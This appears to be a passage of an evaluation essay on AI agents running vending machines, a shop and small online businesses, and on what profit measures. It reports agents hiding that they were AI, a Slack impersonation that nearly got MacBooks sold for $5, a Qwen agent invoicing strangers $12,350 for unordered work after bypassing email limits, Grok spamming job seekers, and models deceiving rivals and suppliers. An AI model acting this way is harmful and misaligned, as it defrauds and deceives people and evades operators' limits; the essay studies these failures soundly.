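Without human checks, the finances would have looked much worse. By August 2025, Andon Labs had seven machines in the offices of AI companies and related firms, with total sales of over $14,000. Andon Labs' *Safety Report August 2025* (2025) concludes that none of the agents had made a meaningful profit "despite regular intervention". (The agents in some of its examples trade under the name of Anthropic's shop, so the two companies' reports aren't independent.)

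An agent running on Claude Sonnet 4 held a "happy hour" and agreed to sell everything for $1, including a Tesla Cybertruck. It also sold one customer $50,000 of store credit for $1,000. The agent estimated that filling the orders would have cost $493,345, against $40 in revenue. After a customer questioned whether the offer made financial sense, the agent asked Andon Labs for advice and then cancelled the orders. In another case, someone copied an Andon Labs employee's Slack profile and persuaded an agent to sell MacBooks for $5 each. No order went through, because a person had to approve every purchase.

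Each of these would add at most one to a simple count of interventions, though either could have bankrupted the business. Anthropic kept the same safeguard in its second phase and reports that the agents still needed "a great deal of human support", partly to move goods and partly to get the agents out of bad deals.

Andon Labs gave an agent more freedom in April 2026, when it opened a shop called Andon Market in San Francisco. The agent, Luna, got $100,000, the same sum as in Suleyman's test, along with a three-year lease and the goal of making a profit, according to KTVU's *New store managed by AI agents opens in San Francisco*. Luna advertised jobs, interviewed applicants and hired staff, but it made scheduling errors and placed large orders that the shop didn't need. The main surplus was candles, according to Bloomberg's *An AI Agent Takes Over a Store and Orders Too Many Candles* (2026).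 daily.dev's *We gave an AI a 3 year retail lease in SF*, which summarises Andon Labs' own account, adds that Luna didn't tell some applicants it was an AI when it judged that telling them would put them off.

Luna predicted that the shop would make a profit within three months, but the founders told KTVU this was unlikely. These reports date from the shop's first weeks, too early to show whether it did.

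Petersson describes such businesses as having no human "decision-makers", according to Fortune (2026), although people still do the physical work and Andon Labs legally employs them. Axios' *We visited San Francisco's AI-run store so you don't have to* (2026) describes attendants greeting customers and filling shelves, which is no more help than a human manager would get. But people may also make some of the decisions. In Andon Market's *On Running a Real Business*, a post in Luna's name, the agent reports making dozens of decisions a day and turning to a human "Board" when its tools break or it is unsure about strategy. A reader had asked for logs that separated human decisions from the AI's. The post gives examples instead, which are weak evidence because they are the agent's own description of its independence.

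### What the simulation predicted

The table compares failures in the original Vending-Bench with those in real shops. The last row includes a café that Andon Labs opened in Stockholm, which Willison (2026) describes in *Our AI started a cafe in Stockholm*.

| Failure | In the simulation | In real premises |
|---|---|---|
| Acting on false facts | Filled the machine before the goods arrived | Gave out a payment account that didn't exist |
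| Escalating a small problem | Reported a $2 fee to the FBI | Sent alarmed emails to Anthropic's security team |
| Ordering badly | Bought new stock instead of using what was in storage | Ordered too many candles |
| Giving in to customers | Impossible | Gave discounts, free goods and $50,000 of credit |
| Breaking rules nobody mentioned | Impossible | Offered a wage below California's legal minimum |
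| Misjudging the premises | Impossible | Ordered 120 eggs for a café without a stove |

The simulation predicted the first three kinds of failure quite well. It couldn't have predicted that agents would give in to customers, one of the most expensive weaknesses, because it calculated sales with a formula and had no customers who could ask for discounts. The second version of Vending-Bench draws on what Andon Labs learned from its real machines, and adds some of this pressure through refund demands and dishonest suppliers.

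The designers of a simulation would probably not have thought to include some of the other problems. An Anthropic engineer asked Claudius for a contract to buy onions in January at a price fixed in advance. Both agents were ready to sign until another employee told them about a 1958 American law that bans trade in onion futures. In a simulation without that law, the contract would have been an ordinary sale.

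But the real shops recovered more often than the simulated ones. Claude 3.5 Sonnet's simulated business never reopened after the agent wrote to the FBI, whereas Claudius went back to selling snacks soon after claiming to be human. One likely reason is that real customers and colleagues kept writing to the agent, correcting its mistakes and giving it new work. In the simulation, an agent that stopped using its tools received only the same automatic reminder to continue.

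### Two trials by Bottleneck Labs

Bottleneck Labs, a company that experiments with AI-run businesses, ran two trials in 2026 that came closer than Project Vend or Andon Market to requiring an agent to start a business from nothing. The company reported the results itself, and nobody has replicated them.

Bottleneck Labs' *We Gave GPT 5.6 Sol a Real Business* describes the first trial, held in July. An agent took over a simple, existing iPhone app with 61 users and had 24 hours, $350 and its own computer to grow the business. It ended with 66 users, $250.50 and no new revenue. The agent improved the app's code but couldn't advertise the app, because bot detection kept the agent off sites such as Reddit and logins to the advertising services failed. It then tried to buy customers by spending $99.50 on a service that supplies testers and setting up the campaign so that they had a reason to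 pay for the app. In the last 12 hours it changed the price six times, finally making the app free.

Not all of this was the agent's fault. The bank's system for issuing virtual cards was broken, and Bottleneck Labs admits it hadn't tested that system properly. The agent never noticed that the Chrome browser was using up the computer's memory, and it lost three of its 24 hours to the resulting crash.

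The second trial, Bottleneck Labs' *7 AI models ran real businesses* (September 2026), gave each of seven agents, all running on different models, a computer, $300 in a bank account, an email address and a way to take payments. They had 72 hours and one instruction: "Make as much money as you can, starting now." None of them earned anything, apart from $5 that the agent running on Grok 4.5 paid itself. Together they spent about $360 of their $2,100, sent 2,797 emails and drew 11 genuine visitors to their websites.

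The Qwen 3.8 agent offered to check people's public code for faults. It sent free reports to the code's owners until its email services cut it off. It then noticed that the payment company Stripe emails invoices directly to customers, and sent strangers 50 invoices, totaling $12,350, for work they had never ordered. In its logs, it considered whether this was too aggressive and concluded that the invoices were legitimate sales. The Grok agent collected about 780 addresses of job seekers from a public forum and emailed them offers to rewrite their CVs, sometimes several times a day. When it reached its email limit, it also sent invoices, totaling $81. Bottleneck Labs stopped both agents and cancelled all the invoices.

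Almost every agent spent most of its time in pauses that it had started itself. The one running on Meta's Muse paused for more than 40 hours straight.

Each model had only one run, so the trial can't be used to rank the models. Bottleneck Labs also cut two of the runs short. The company has published the full logs, so others can check its account.

### What a profit measures

Profit depends on several things besides how well a system can pursue a long task, including luck. A system could pass Suleyman's test by staking all $100,000 on a single bet that returns ten times the stake, and at fair odds it would win one time in ten. Results from ordinary trading also vary a lot. In Vending-Bench, Claude 3.5 Sonnet more than quadrupled its money on average, but it ended with more than it started with in only three of its five runs. An evaluator who saw only one of the other two runs might have concluded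 that the model couldn't run a vending machine.

Starting capital also affects results. When Backlund and Petersson cut GPT-4o mini's initial balance from $500 to $100, it sold far fewer items, because the daily fee used up the money before it could buy stock. Growth multiples aren't comparable between agents that start with different amounts. Claude Opus 5 multiplied its simulated $500 by 22, more than twice the growth Suleyman asks for, but it couldn't have put $100,000 to use in one vending machine. Bottleneck Labs' agents, by contrast, had only $300 each and three days to find customers who had never heard of them, and many people would also have earned nothing under those conditions.

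An AI system can't legally own a bank account, sign a lease or employ anyone, so a person or company has to do these things for it. In its first trial, Bottleneck Labs' agent tried to pay the testing service in three ways. It couldn't get the security code for its virtual card, its session with a second card provider had expired, and it had no login for a bank transfer. As with a CAPTCHA, such failures partly reflect a lack of permission rather than ability. Profit therefore depends on how well someone prepared the accounts as well as on what the agent did with them.

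A willingness to deceive can raise profits, at least in the short run. The Qwen agent's invoices averaged $247. If one recipient had paid by mistake, the agent would have nearly doubled its capital and come first by a wide margin.

In the simulated competition that Claude Opus 5 won, GPT-5.6 Sol persuaded its rivals to charge at least $2.15 for drinks that cost them $1.50, then cut its own price to $2.14, according to the TechCrunch account that Reece (2026) quotes. Andon Labs had earlier found several Claude models deceiving others in simulations to increase their balances. Andon Labs' *Opus 4.8 on Vending-Bench* (2026) reports that Claude Opus 4.8 behaved better than its predecessors and earned less. *Fable 5 on Vending-Bench* (2026) reports that the next model returned to the earlier behaviour.

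The evidence does not show that honest agents always earn less. Blockchain.News' *GPT‑5.5 Beats Claude Opus 4.7 in Andon Labs’ Vending‑Bench Arena* (2026) reports a claim by OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, that GPT-5.5 won with clean tactics while Opus 4.7 lied to suppliers and refused refunds. Altman has an interest in that description, but he was citing Andon Labs' results. Opus 4.8 may also have earned less for reasons other than honesty, such as being easier for suppliers to cheat.

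Costs that don't appear in an agent's account can exceed its profit. Running the seven models cost Bottleneck Labs about $2,800, or $400 per agent, which is more than each agent had available to invest. An agent that made $200 in three days would have shown a profit in its account but still lost its owner money.

A final balance also can't show why an agent did well or badly. *AutoVend* (2026), a newer simulation in which agents run vending machines at several sites, therefore scores different parts of the work separately and tracks them over time. It cites other benchmarks that trace gains and losses to particular actions. With such records, an evaluator could distinguish an agent that set sensible prices from one that was lucky with the weather or withheld a customer's refund.

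### Agents that stop working

An agent told to make as much money as possible always has something more to try, so one that sleeps for 40 of its 72 hours doesn't seem to be pursuing the goal very hard. Everitt and colleagues would call this low goal-directedness if the agent could have earned more by working, but it isn't clear that it could have in this trial. None of the agents that worked earned anything from customers, so one that slept through all three days would have kept its $300 and matched or beaten every other honest balance.

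Sleeping can also be sensible, because running a shop consists mostly of waiting. An agent that has written to 20 possible customers may have good reason to pause until they reply. Developers may also have trained their models to finish quickly and avoid wasting computation, which would make the models slow to look for more work unless asked.

When Backlund and Petersson removed the $2 daily fee from the original Vending-Bench, GPT-4o mini tended to get stuck in loops, repeatedly skipping to the next day, and didn't sell more. Even with the fee, o3-mini went through long periods when it just waited while its balance fell by $2 a day. A daily fee lets an evaluator use the score to distinguish patience from giving up, but it doesn't necessarily get the agent back to work.

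The Qwen agent did the opposite. When it reached the limit on its emails, it found a way around it and kept pursuing the same target. This is what Soares means by wanting, and it is also why Bottleneck Labs had to stop the run. This agent would score higher under a criterion that rewards only persistence than one that reached the same limit and went to sleep, although most owners would prefer the second.

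To find out why an agent is idle, an evaluator could check what it arranged before it stopped. An agent that asked to be woken when a customer writes can still make a sale, while one that set a 40-hour timer with unanswered messages in its inbox can't make one until the timer ends. The evaluator could confirm this by sending an order an hour after the agent stops and timing the reply.
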